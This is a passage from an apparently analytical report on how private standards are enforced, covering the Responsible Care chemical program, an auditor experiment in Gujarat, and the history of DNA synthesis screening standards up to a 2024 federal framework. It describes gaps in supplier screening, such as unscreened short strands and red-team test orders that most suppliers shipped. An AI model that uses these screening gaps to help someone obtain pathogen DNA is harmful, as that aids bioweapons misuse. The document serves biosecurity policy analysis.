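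A buyer learns as little as consumers do from a long record without an attack. The earlier odds of a disaster were 1 in 5,000 a year for a lax supplier and 1 in 100,000 for a strict one. If a buyer initially thinks its supplier is equally likely to be lax or strict, ten years without a disaster should lower its estimate of the chance that the supplier is lax from 50 percent to 49.95 percent.

An inspector can examine the supplier's software and written procedures to confirm that it is able to screen orders, but an employee with a backlog may still approve orders without checking them.

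### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the best-studied example of a private standard with weak enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The association required all its members to take part. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year in a report signed by the chief executive.

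King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." In Shapiro's terms, a cheat who was caught would have lost almost no business, so even certain detection would not have deterred cheating.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions reports that plants must file with the federal government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Neither of two statistical models showed any benefit from membership. In the first, members improved more slowly than other companies.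 In the second, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. That result is weak evidence that membership did no harm, because it is based only on the few companies that joined or left.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress even though they had not outperformed other companies. King and Lenox suggest that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike.

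Their first model may not have separated the effect of joining from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to do so in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. In an example from their earlier working paper, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the program without directly changing that plant's pollution. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the others.

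They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution from all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

The same economists reached a very different result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 percent. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The results probably differ from those for pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and is hard to hide, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. DNA screening is closer to pollution control in this respect.

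From 2005 the association required members to have an outside auditor certify them every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. In a 2014 version of that study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li and colleagues suggest that companies were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, though that would not explain the lack of a discernible effect on emissions.

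### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Outside auditors also have an incentive to cheat. Maurer cites the economist Carlo Scarpa, who extended Shapiro's kind of analysis to auditors. An auditor with a good reputation can quietly cut its effort and keep the money until somebody notices. If the company being inspected chooses the auditor, the auditor may also gain customers by being lenient.

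*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes how a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof.

The strongest evidence about auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 it had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

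Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years with the regulator's help. Their sample contained 473 plants, about half of which they placed at random in the new system. It changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
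- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

To measure how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to plants that were still using it. They found that 29 percent of the audits there falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news report on the experiment, adds that 59 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, but standard audits cited only 7 percent of plants for doing so.

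The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The incentives therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of auditor. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties.

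The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and rechecks would be less effective if plants could still choose lenient auditors. A private coalition that copied the system would also need a substitute for the regulator's power to close a plant or cut off its electricity.

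Gujarat later adopted much of the design. In 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the 2015 reform.

Underwriters Laboratories, the testing service that grew out of the fire insurance industry, stayed reliable even though manufacturers' fees funded it. Lytton describes several safeguards. The laboratory charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and it rotated inspectors in its larger regions. Councils of people with no commercial interest in the products had to approve its results. The insurers that required its certificate also lost money when a product caught fire.

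### Why large buyers have a reason to look

Maurer similarly argues that anchor firms gain directly from compliance, whereas Shapiro's and Scarpa's models assume that enforcers do not. An anchor firm's own business may suffer if a supplier breaks the rules, and it receives none of the money the supplier saves by cheating. Maurer connects this to a common rule of thumb that the companies closest to consumers should pay for audits, since they are the most vulnerable to a backlash.

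Rival suppliers might also report cheats, but Maurer notes that they may earn more by ignoring one another's violations. A buyer does not share in those gains. It can also cancel a contract on its own, whereas antitrust law often restricts the penalties a trade association can impose on its members.

This argument is strongest for a buyer that fears the attack itself, but a buyer that mainly fears embarrassment may prefer not to know whether its supplier is careless. Suppose an anchor firm thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its supplier is careless. Each year, the public has a 1 percent chance of finding out about a careless supplier, and the firm would then lose $50 million in sales. Doing nothing therefore costs the firm an expected $100,000 a year.

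An inspection costs $50,000, and replacing a careless supplier costs another $50,000. If the firm could keep a bad result secret, the expected cost of inspecting would be $60,000, and the firm would inspect. But if a bad result has a 1 percent chance of leaking and causing the same scandal, the expected cost rises to $160,000, and the firm does better to accept the supplier's assurances.

Fear of an attack can reverse that decision. If a careless supplier adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, and the regulatory backlash would cost the firm $3 billion, doing nothing costs another $120,000 a year. The total of $220,000 now exceeds the cost of looking. Maurer's reply therefore depends on why the buyer wants the standard. His evidence that anchor firms enforce their rules is anecdotal. He reports that executives often disagree about how much priority to give enforcement, but sometimes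 agree to drop a violator.

A coalition could make ignorance harder by sending inspection results to someone outside the buyer's company. For example, King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to assess its own plants, twice passed its findings to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders," who have the independence to punish a company and the means to investigate it.

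### Four ways of checking

A buyers' coalition can ask suppliers to vouch for themselves, require them to hire an auditor, inspect them itself or test them without warning.

| Method | Who checks | What the check can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The supplier | What the supplier is willing to put in writing | A false statement costs nothing unless someone else investigates |
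| Paid audit | An auditor the supplier hires | Procedures, records and conditions during a visit | The supplier can choose a lenient auditor |
| Buyer audit | The buyer's staff or an auditor the buyer pays | The same things, with a threat to cancel orders behind the questions | The buyer may prefer not to know |
| Unannounced testing | A tester who poses as a customer | How the supplier handles a real order | The test covers only the kinds of attack it imitates |

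Self-attestation is cheap enough to use with every supplier, and a signed statement can give a buyer grounds to cancel a contract later. But the experience of Responsible Care suggests that self-attestation achieves little on its own when the benefits of compliance go to people outside the firm.

Audits can examine things that test orders can't, such as how a supplier stores its records. But most audits are announced in advance. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the day. When buyers run the audits, suppliers can't choose their auditor, but a supplier with 50 customers may face 50 inspections unless the buyers share their results.

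Unannounced tests come closest to measuring what an attacker would experience, and they can be very simple. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 a campaign organization, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

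A single test purchase is poor evidence about a DNA supplier, because even a compliant one will sometimes miss a dangerous order. Suppose a compliant supplier detects 90 percent of test orders and a careless one 60 percent. If the buyer places ten orders and drops any supplier that misses at least three, it will drop 83 percent of careless suppliers but also 7 percent of compliant ones. If it drops only those that miss at least four, it will drop 62 percent of careless suppliers and 1 percent of compliant ones.

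A supplier's reason to comply depends on the difference between these two chances of losing its business. With $20 million at stake, a careless supplier's expected loss under the four-miss rule is $12 million higher than a compliant one's. The test orders have to resemble real ones, because suppliers that learn to recognize the testers can screen only the testers' orders.

Coalitions can also use surprise tests to keep auditors honest. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, but the auditors did not know which ones.

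## Synthetic DNA to 2010: two rival screening standards

Engelhardt and Maurer model drug companies that buy DNA from competing suppliers, so their theory should fit the early gene synthesis industry better than any other. In November 2009 the industry's suppliers finished two competing screening standards about two weeks apart, and the US government published its own draft later that month.

### How screening works

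DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, A, C, G and T, whose order carries genetic information. A customer enters a sequence of these letters on a supplier's website and pays by credit card. The supplier builds the strand, checks it, puts it into bacteria that make many copies, and ships it by express mail. Researchers use the DNA to study cells and develop vaccines and medicines. They also buy short single strands, called oligonucleotides, which are easier to make than whole genes.

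The same service could supply part of a virus. In 2002 scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA, and in 2005 another team recreated the 1918 influenza virus. Lentzos (2012), in *Synthetic biology, security and governance*, stresses that it would be technically difficult to make a virus from DNA or to turn a virus into a weapon. But a company selling the DNA can question the buyer before filling the order.

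In sequence screening, software compares an order with the known sequences of dangerous organisms. A close match, or hit, doesn't prove that the order is dangerous, because harmless microbes share many routine genes with dangerous ones, so a biologist may have to work out what the ordered gene does. In customer screening, the supplier checks who the buyer is, whether they are on lists of people and organizations linked to terrorism or weapons programs, and what the DNA is for. A request to ship to a post office box is a warning sign.

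Blue Heron Biotechnology, founded in Washington State in 2001, was one of the first suppliers to screen both customers and sequences. In *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), the biosecurity specialist Jonathan Tucker recounts that the company began with customer checks and added sequence screening after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever, from the company. Software could identify the virus but not the purpose of the order. Blue Heron's staff reviewed the order, which was presumably for vaccine research, and filled it. By then they had found many pathogen sequences but no customer with malicious intent.

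### A newspaper buys a piece of smallpox

On June 14, 2006, the British newspaper the Guardian reported that its science correspondent had bought a fragment of smallpox DNA and received it at home. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only a few guarded laboratories hold samples. *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006) gives the price of the fragment as $61.11. The supplier, VH Bio, had not screened the sequence. Its chairman said in Down To Earth's *DNA sequences of smallpox and other pathogens available online* that the company did not usually screen orders of fewer than 100 letters and that no regulation required background checks.

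The fragment was harmless. The Register's skeptical report, *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006), pointed out that it was 78 letters long, while the whole genome has about 185,000. Robert Jones, a designer of screening software, had helped the newspaper that bought the fragment make sure it was safe. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy thought specialists were already dealing with the problem and called the newspaper's article irresponsible because it might encourage another stunt.

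The purchase caused alarm because it showed people outside biology how easily anyone could order DNA. It also raised doubts about screening, because VH Bio compared the sequence with pathogen databases afterward and found no match. This surprised Jones, who had designed the fragment so that an ordinary comparison would link it to smallpox.

Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, gives the article much of the credit for what followed. The reporters had also asked Randy Rettberg, president of the student genetic engineering competition iGEM, for smallpox parts. He was suspicious but did not call the FBI. Oye argues that if Rettberg had called, the story would have lost its point and the industry would have lost its motive to act. In *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the American research consortium EBRC also attributes much of the attention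 on screening to the Guardian's purchase.

Tucker reports that by the mid-2000s many American and European suppliers already screened orders, though their methods varied and a few companies refused to screen at all. The article may therefore have done more to prompt suppliers to seek a common method than to start screening.

### Experts or software

Blue Heron, Geneart and five other suppliers formed a consortium in the summer of 2006. They worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In April 2007 five German companies founded another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Maurer dates the start of its work on a standard to that year, but Lok writes in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, a news report from November 2009, that the standard had been in development for a year and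 a half, which would put the start in spring 2008.

The IASB wanted a biologist to examine hits. Maurer reports that someone with a doctorate might spend up to two hours on an order, and he calls this a significant burden when the average order cost just $10,000.

A rough calculation suggests the burden is smaller. If a biologist costs $100 an hour, two hours cost $200, or 2 percent of an average order. If one order in 20 needs the full two hours, the average cost is $10 per order, or 0.1 percent. A supplier with very thin margins could lose its profit on a flagged order, but the expense would barely affect its business as a whole. Tucker also calls screening cheap compared with the suppliers' other costs.

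In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, nevertheless proposed a system without the experts. Software would compare each order with a frequently updated list of sequences linked to virulence, the ability to cause disease. This would be fast and cheap but would catch less than existing methods. Maurer attributes the proposal to an American trade association, while Tucker and Lok attribute it to the two companies.

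Maurer warned at the time in an interview with *Nature* that one company with a lower standard could "drag the industry down to a lower level" (quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists’ hands*). His later theory predicts the opposite when strict buyers control a critical mass of demand. In this case, other suppliers resisted the lower standard, and by September its supporters had backed off.

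### The Cambridge meeting and the IGSC

The IASB finished its code on November 3, 2009, in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Maurer places the meeting in October). US officials attended, as did several uncommitted suppliers and AstraZeneca, a drug company that was one of the industry's biggest customers. Maurer writes that AstraZeneca clearly wanted suppliers to regulate themselves but carefully avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. In his view, this left suppliers free to choose any standard, as long as they had one.

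Tucker adds that AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to comply with "the screening guidelines," but he does not specify which of the three sets then in circulation he means. A buyer that accepts any of them uses its purchasing power to exclude suppliers that do not screen, but lets the others choose between experts and software.

Under the IASB code, a molecular biologist or similar expert assesses each hit, and the supplier fills the order only if the customer proves legitimate. The code lets each company decide whether to investigate what a gene does. The IASB also planned a seal of approval, yearly certification, and fake orders to test whether suppliers were screening. It was building a shared database of virulence genes so that companies would not have to research the same sequences repeatedly.

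All five IASB members adopted the code, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon followed. Maurer counts two large Chinese companies that joined within weeks, presumably to keep their access to Western customers, especially big drug companies.

Geneart and Blue Heron told Lok that their own practices differed little from the code, but they did not sign it. According to Tucker, they objected to leaving technical decisions to an expert group that was not accountable to the participating companies. About two weeks after the meeting, they announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with DNA2.0, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript. The consortium had its own protocol, and the five companies together had more than 80 percent of the world market for synthetic genes.

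The IGSC protocol closely resembled the IASB code and included the expert review that DNA2.0 and Geneart had tried to avoid. It also required suppliers to keep records for eight years and to refuse any order for a complete infectious virus or working toxin on the US Select Agent List, which then named 82 pathogens and toxins. The main difference was who controlled the rules. Any interested company could help write the IASB code, while the IGSC's members wrote theirs in secret and kept the sole right to change it. Smaller suppliers worried that the large ones would ignore their interests.

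| Standard | Who wrote it | What the software looks for | Who handles a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA2.0 and Geneart proposal, mid-2009 | The two largest suppliers | Matches with a set list of virulence-related sequences | Software alone |
| IASB code, November 2009 | Mainly German companies, with others invited | Matches with listed pathogens | An expert, who also considers the customer |
| IGSC protocol, November 2009 | Five large suppliers | Matches between the whole order and international databases | An expert, with further customer checks |
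| US guidance, draft 2009, final 2010 | Federal agencies | Orders closer to a select agent than to anything else | The supplier, through follow-up screening |

### The government's weaker guidance

The US government published its draft in the Federal Register on November 27, 2009, and made compliance voluntary. In 2006, a federal advisory board had recommended mandatory screening, but officials feared that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad. They also thought the technology was changing too fast for fixed regulations.

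The draft recommended a method called Best Match. Software would compare an order with GenBank, a large public database of sequences, and flag it only if the closest match was a select agent. Critics at a January 2010 workshop pointed out that this would miss dangerous organisms that were not on the select agent list. Both private standards were designed to catch those organisms.

The draft guidelines called for customer screening as well as computer screening, and HHS, the US health department, recommended follow-up screening where necessary in the final version of October 2010. Maurer therefore overstates the case in writing that the guidelines relied entirely on computers. But Best Match would send too few orders to a human reviewer, and Loke still rates the government's document as weaker than either private standard.

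Maurer also says that the American companies lobbied heavily for this outcome. The IGSC's founding statement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, mentions more than three years of close consultation with the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State. This confirms that the companies had access, but not that they asked for a weaker rule. The guidance may also have surprised people less than Maurer suggests. At the Cambridge meeting, a State Department official told Lok that it would resemble the IASB code, apart from some details.

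### How a weak official rule crowds out a stronger private one

After the draft appeared, many executives argued that further private standards were unnecessary because their companies already did more than the government wanted. Maurer reports that internal discussions about developing such standards essentially stopped. His source is a personal communication from Markus Fischer of Entelechon, the German supplier whose chief executive was the main architect of the IASB code.

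Economists call this crowding out. The guidance didn't prevent companies from doing more, but it gave them less reason to. Writing a standard takes executives' time, and some executives see it as insurance in case the government does nothing useful. That insurance is worth less once officials publish a rule that companies find acceptable.

Legal liability can have the same effect. If no official rule exists, a court deciding whether a supplier took reasonable care may look to the industry's best practice. Once a rule exists, the supplier can argue that it did what the government recommended. Tucker expected compliance to give companies a good deal of legal protection. Oye is more cautious, writing that compliance usually does not guarantee immunity, though a company that ignores the guidance risks a lawsuit if something goes wrong. Either way, the extra precautions in a private standard give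 the supplier less legal benefit than before.

Buyers may also settle for the official rule. A drug company that cannot judge screening methods itself can tell critics that its suppliers follow federal guidance. If enough buyers do this, those who insist on the private standard fall below the critical mass, and a supplier that meets only the official rule can survive. A participant in the January workshop similarly warned that companies that wanted cheap screening would adopt Best Match and their competitors would have to follow.

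Companies kept their existing rules over the next two years, though the guidance may have discouraged them from strengthening those rules. The IASB welcomed the draft guidance and continued setting up an international group of technical experts, according to Bionity's *IASB Welcomes New Recommendations of the U.S. Government for Biosecurity*. When Oye attended an industry meeting in March 2012, both associations were still maintaining screening software and databases. Engelhardt and Maurer wrote the same year that private standards for artificial DNA significantly exceeded official requirements.

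The guidance also made screening easier by letting suppliers blame the government for delays, which a private standard could not have done. When customers complained, suppliers described the voluntary guidelines as requirements.

### How well the industry fits the conditions

The industry fits the conditions of high fixed costs and thin margins reasonably well. Tucker describes economies of scale and intense price competition, with automated suppliers forcing less efficient ones out of business. He gives no figures for margins or for the volume a supplier needed to survive, so his account is not enough to calculate the critical mass.

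The evidence that large buyers mattered is weaker. AstraZeneca is the only company that either Tucker or Maurer names as demanding screening, and neither reports its share of orders. Oye found that some drug companies with established track records made their own DNA because they valued speed, quality control and secrecy. Such companies could not press suppliers by threatening to withdraw orders. Tucker expected large customers to have a great deal of leverage as the industry consolidated, but that is more a prediction about later years than an explanation of what happened in 2009.

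Loke's figure of four companies with 80 percent of the market, like the IGSC's similar share, is hard to reconcile with Maurer's description of many small suppliers. The leading suppliers could still have had little bargaining power, since a company with a fifth of a small market may be much smaller than AstraZeneca and badly need its orders. But if the five largest suppliers adopt the same rule, a buyer that wants a stricter one must turn to the remaining 20 percent of the market, which may lack the capacity to serve it.

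Market concentration also made the standards' coverage look better than it was. The five IGSC members, the five IASB members and Generay were 11 of the roughly 50 companies that could make gene-length DNA, or about 22 percent, but accounted for more than 80 percent of sales. Other companies may have screened without signing either standard.

Tucker doubted that a supplier could profit by refusing to screen. Screening was so cheap that skipping it would give no real price advantage, and the black market was too small to keep such a supplier in business. But a lax supplier could survive by selling to ordinary customers who don't care about screening.

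### Why the companies agreed

Maurer, the main source for the claim that buyers drove the process, helped formulate the IASB code. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) describes the code as a collaboration with the Goldman School, where he worked. His role gave him access that outsiders lacked, but also a stake in how people saw the result. Tucker confirms most of the sequence of events, but he quotes Maurer on why companies would comply, so his account is not fully independent on that point.

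Oye offers a better check because he asked managers of DNA suppliers about their motives. They told him that screening cost little and turned away few customers, that they feared liability, and that ignoring the guidelines would bring bad publicity and stricter regulation, especially in Europe. Their reasons did not include pressure from large buyers. This counts against Maurer's explanation, but not decisively, because Oye asked why companies followed the government's guidance in 2012, not why they wrote private standards in 2009.

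Fear of regulation would explain the timing. The first consortium formed in the same summer as the Guardian's story, which reported urgent calls for regulation, and interest in new private rules faded once the government had settled on voluntary guidance. But companies that wanted insurance against government inaction would also have stopped then, so the end of the drafting doesn't show which motive mattered more. The IASB does not seem to have been trying to keep the government out, since Lentzos quotes its 2008 workshop report as calling the enforcement of standards "a government task."

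Idealism explains some of the early work better than profit does. Blue Heron screened customers and orders years before anyone proposed a common standard, and volunteers ran the first consortium. Even Engelhardt and Maurer credit idealistic executives with driving the initiative. The first consortium's decline suggests such enthusiasm was hard to sustain without paid staff or outside pressure.

The small number of large suppliers helps explain how the IGSC agreed on a protocol so quickly, but not why its members gave up on the cheaper method. Tucker attributes that decision to resistance within the industry. Demand from drug companies may also have contributed, but AstraZeneca's orders probably weren't the deciding factor, since the company refused to endorse a level of effort.

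The Chinese companies provide the strongest evidence about buyer leverage, because they had less reason than Western suppliers to fear American or European regulators and much to gain from Western customers. Yet when Tucker wrote in early 2010, most of China's leading suppliers had endorsed neither private standard. If buyers accounting for enough of the demand had insisted on screening, those suppliers would have had to sign or lose the business.

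## Synthetic DNA since 2010: from voluntary screening to federal purchasing rules

The five companies that founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 had about 80 percent of the world market for synthetic genes. Suppliers that do not screen are still in business, even though that share exceeds the critical mass of 70 percent needed to impose screening on everyone else in the invented market of 100,000 orders. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite expert estimates that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, about the same share as was outside the consortium at the start.

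### Why 80 percent was not a critical mass

The 80 percent figure in the IGSC's founding announcement was its members' share of the capacity to make DNA, whereas critical mass is a share of demand. Even if the members' sales matched their capacity, many of their customers may have chosen them for price or speed and been just as willing to buy from a lax supplier.

Suppose screening suppliers fill 80,000 of the 100,000 orders in the invented market, but customers who insist on screening place only 10 percent of all orders. A lax supplier can compete for the other 90,000, three times the 30,000 it needs to break even. The tuna canners imposed their standard by refusing to buy other tuna, but the DNA suppliers agreed on theirs among themselves and had no orders to withdraw from a company that never joined.

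Export law probably led to some of the screening that buyers did not demand. Suppliers have long needed to screen to comply with export controls in more than 50 countries, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. A company that ships dangerous sequences abroad without a license risks a penalty, so it has a reason to check for listed pathogens whatever its customers want. Export controls don't give that reason to a supplier that sells only in its own country.

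### Cheaper DNA and the cost of checking

In 2002, the DNA for the laboratory-built poliovirus cost $300,000. IFP estimates that the same material now costs less than $1,000, and that a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. The cost of a biologist's time has not fallen in the same way. IFP's earlier *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warned that screening would make up a growing share of the cost of DNA as synthesis became cheaper.

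The table compares the $10,000 average order that Maurer reported for the industry's early years with the orders IFP describes. The expert's time costs $100 an hour, as in the earlier calculation. The costs of checking a customer come from a recent study, cited by IFP, that compared a human reviewer with one assisted by AI.

| Check | Cost | Share of a $10,000 order | Share of a $210 order | Share of a $70 order |
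|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours of expert review for one flagged order | $200 | 2% | 95% | 286% |
| The same review, averaged over 20 orders of which one is flagged | $10 | 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| Customer check by a human reviewer | $14.04 | 0.1% | 7% | 20% |
| Customer check assisted by AI | $1.18 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 2% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because early orders probably averaged more than one gene. But a review that once took a small part of an order's revenue can now cost more than the order brings in.

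In the invented market, cheaper DNA lowers the critical mass by shrinking margins and raises it by expanding the market. Suppose the margin falls from $100 to $10 an order and customers respond by placing 2 million orders a year instead of 100,000. A lax supplier with $3 million of fixed costs now needs 300,000 orders, or 15 percent of the market. Before, it needed 30,000 orders, or 30 percent. The number of orders it needs has grown tenfold, but the market has grown twentyfold, so the critical mass rises from 70 to 85 percent.

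If screening costs $10 an order and raises the market price by the same amount, a lax supplier can keep the extra $10. In the old market, this raises its margin from $100 to $110 and the critical mass by less than three percentage points. In the new market, its margin doubles to $20, so it can break even on 150,000 orders. Strict buyers must then make up more than 92.5 percent of demand to make lax supply unprofitable.

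Automation could undo most of this effect. If the check cost $1.18 an order, skipping it would raise the lax supplier's margin only to $11.18, and the critical mass would be about 87 percent. IFP adds that free software already makes sequence screening cheap, so the main expense is checking customers. The cost per order also depends on how often customers return, since a supplier may need to check an established customer only once.

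### New suppliers, small customers and machines on the bench

Fixed costs have not burdened all suppliers equally. Hovde and colleagues report that about four companies, IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher, have a significant share of the bulk market, and that economies of scale have kept newcomers out more than the cost of screening has. Dozens of smaller suppliers sell specialized products such as very long strands. They can charge high prices for this difficult work, so they need few orders to cover their fixed costs.

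The number of suppliers gives a rough idea of how little business one needs to survive. IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, so the average one has half a percent of the market. If a lax supplier of that size can break even, strict buyers would need to make up more than 99.5 percent of demand to put it out of business. Some small suppliers may depend on investors' money or other lines of business, but it's hard to believe that a supplier needs anything like 30 percent of today's market. Up to five times as many companies make short strands, a business that is presumably even easier to enter.

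Customers have changed too. At $70 a gene, a laboratory with a small grant can order DNA as easily as a drug company can, although figures on how demand divides between them are hard to find. Screening costs more per order for small customers. A $14.04 customer check adds 14 cents an order for a company that places 100 orders and the full $14.04 for a laboratory that places one. IFP notes that a researcher who buys from three suppliers must pass three separate checks. Such a customer has no leverage over them and some reason to prefer the supplier that asks the fewest questions.

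A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. If a machine costs a laboratory $20,000 a year and saves it $50 an order, it breaks even at 400 orders a year, far fewer than any commercial supplier would need. An anchor firm cannot threaten to withdraw orders from a laboratory that makes DNA for itself.

The companies that build the machines are a better target, since they have factories and research costs, and customers to lose. IFP says that few machines are in use so far, and that adding controls now would be much easier than refitting thousands later. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working on the problem full-time.

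### What suppliers told interviewers

The consortium's protocol left members considerable freedom in how they screened. Between September and November 2023, Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, surveyed suppliers and related companies about their practices. They contacted 56 organizations, and 18 responded, including 14 IGSC members and the IGSC itself. The results therefore describe the consortium much better than the companies outside it, and a company with poor practices had good reason to decline.

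Even in this favorable sample, no two companies seemed to screen in exactly the same way. The IGSC protocol required members to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the DNA chain. Only six members used that cutoff, while the others screened everything or set a minimum between 20 and 60 nucleotides. Most respondents that made short single strands screened few or none of them.

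Three suppliers with their own screening databases did not consider the procedure too costly, but the other established consortium members said the cost was noticeable. Several said the largest part of the cost was the delay while a person reviewed a flagged order. Suppliers that screened shorter sequences complained no more than the rest, which Kane and Parker attribute to these companies having chosen the stricter rule themselves. Seven respondents passed some of the cost of screening or export paperwork on to their customers.

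New companies were stricter than established ones. All four in the sample had joined the IGSC before they finished designing their procedures, and three planned to screen sequences as short as 20 to 50 nucleotides. This fits Engelhardt and Maurer's observation that younger DNA companies had proposed stricter rules in 2009. It is also evidence against the simple view that newcomers undermine the standard, though a lax newcomer would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview about security.

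Only seven companies regularly or occasionally evaluated their own screening, usually by running test sequences through it or asking someone they trusted to try to get around it. Some of the others thought automation made such tests unnecessary. The authorities also carried out unannounced audits of one supplier in Germany. Kane and Parker were most concerned that very few companies had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police. The earlier calculations showed that partial coverage does little against a patient attacker whom nobody reports.

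The US government could see little of this. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, called for a shared understanding of what suppliers did in practice, so that even IGSC members would screen effectively. The consortium had also concluded that it needed outside help. In July 2024, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate committee that the industry had asked Congress to regulate it (Esvelt 2024, in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

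When Esvelt's team ordered DNA as a test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024).

Membership therefore made almost no difference, since 24 of the 25 other suppliers also shipped. A standard can cover 80 percent of sales and still stop very little if its rules do not fit the order or staff do not follow them. IFP reports that specialists argued over the methods of a 2025 study with similar findings, but that several unpublished studies, done with extensive help from industry and government, supported its general conclusion.

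### The 2024 framework: buyers without inspectors

The federal government funds much of American biology, but university laboratories place the orders, and each is too small a customer to have much power over a supplier. A condition attached to every federal grant turns thousands of these laboratories into something like an anchor firm. It also prevents free-riding, because no laboratory can leave it to the others to demand security. The government doesn't face the antitrust risk that companies would face if they organized a boycott of insecure suppliers.

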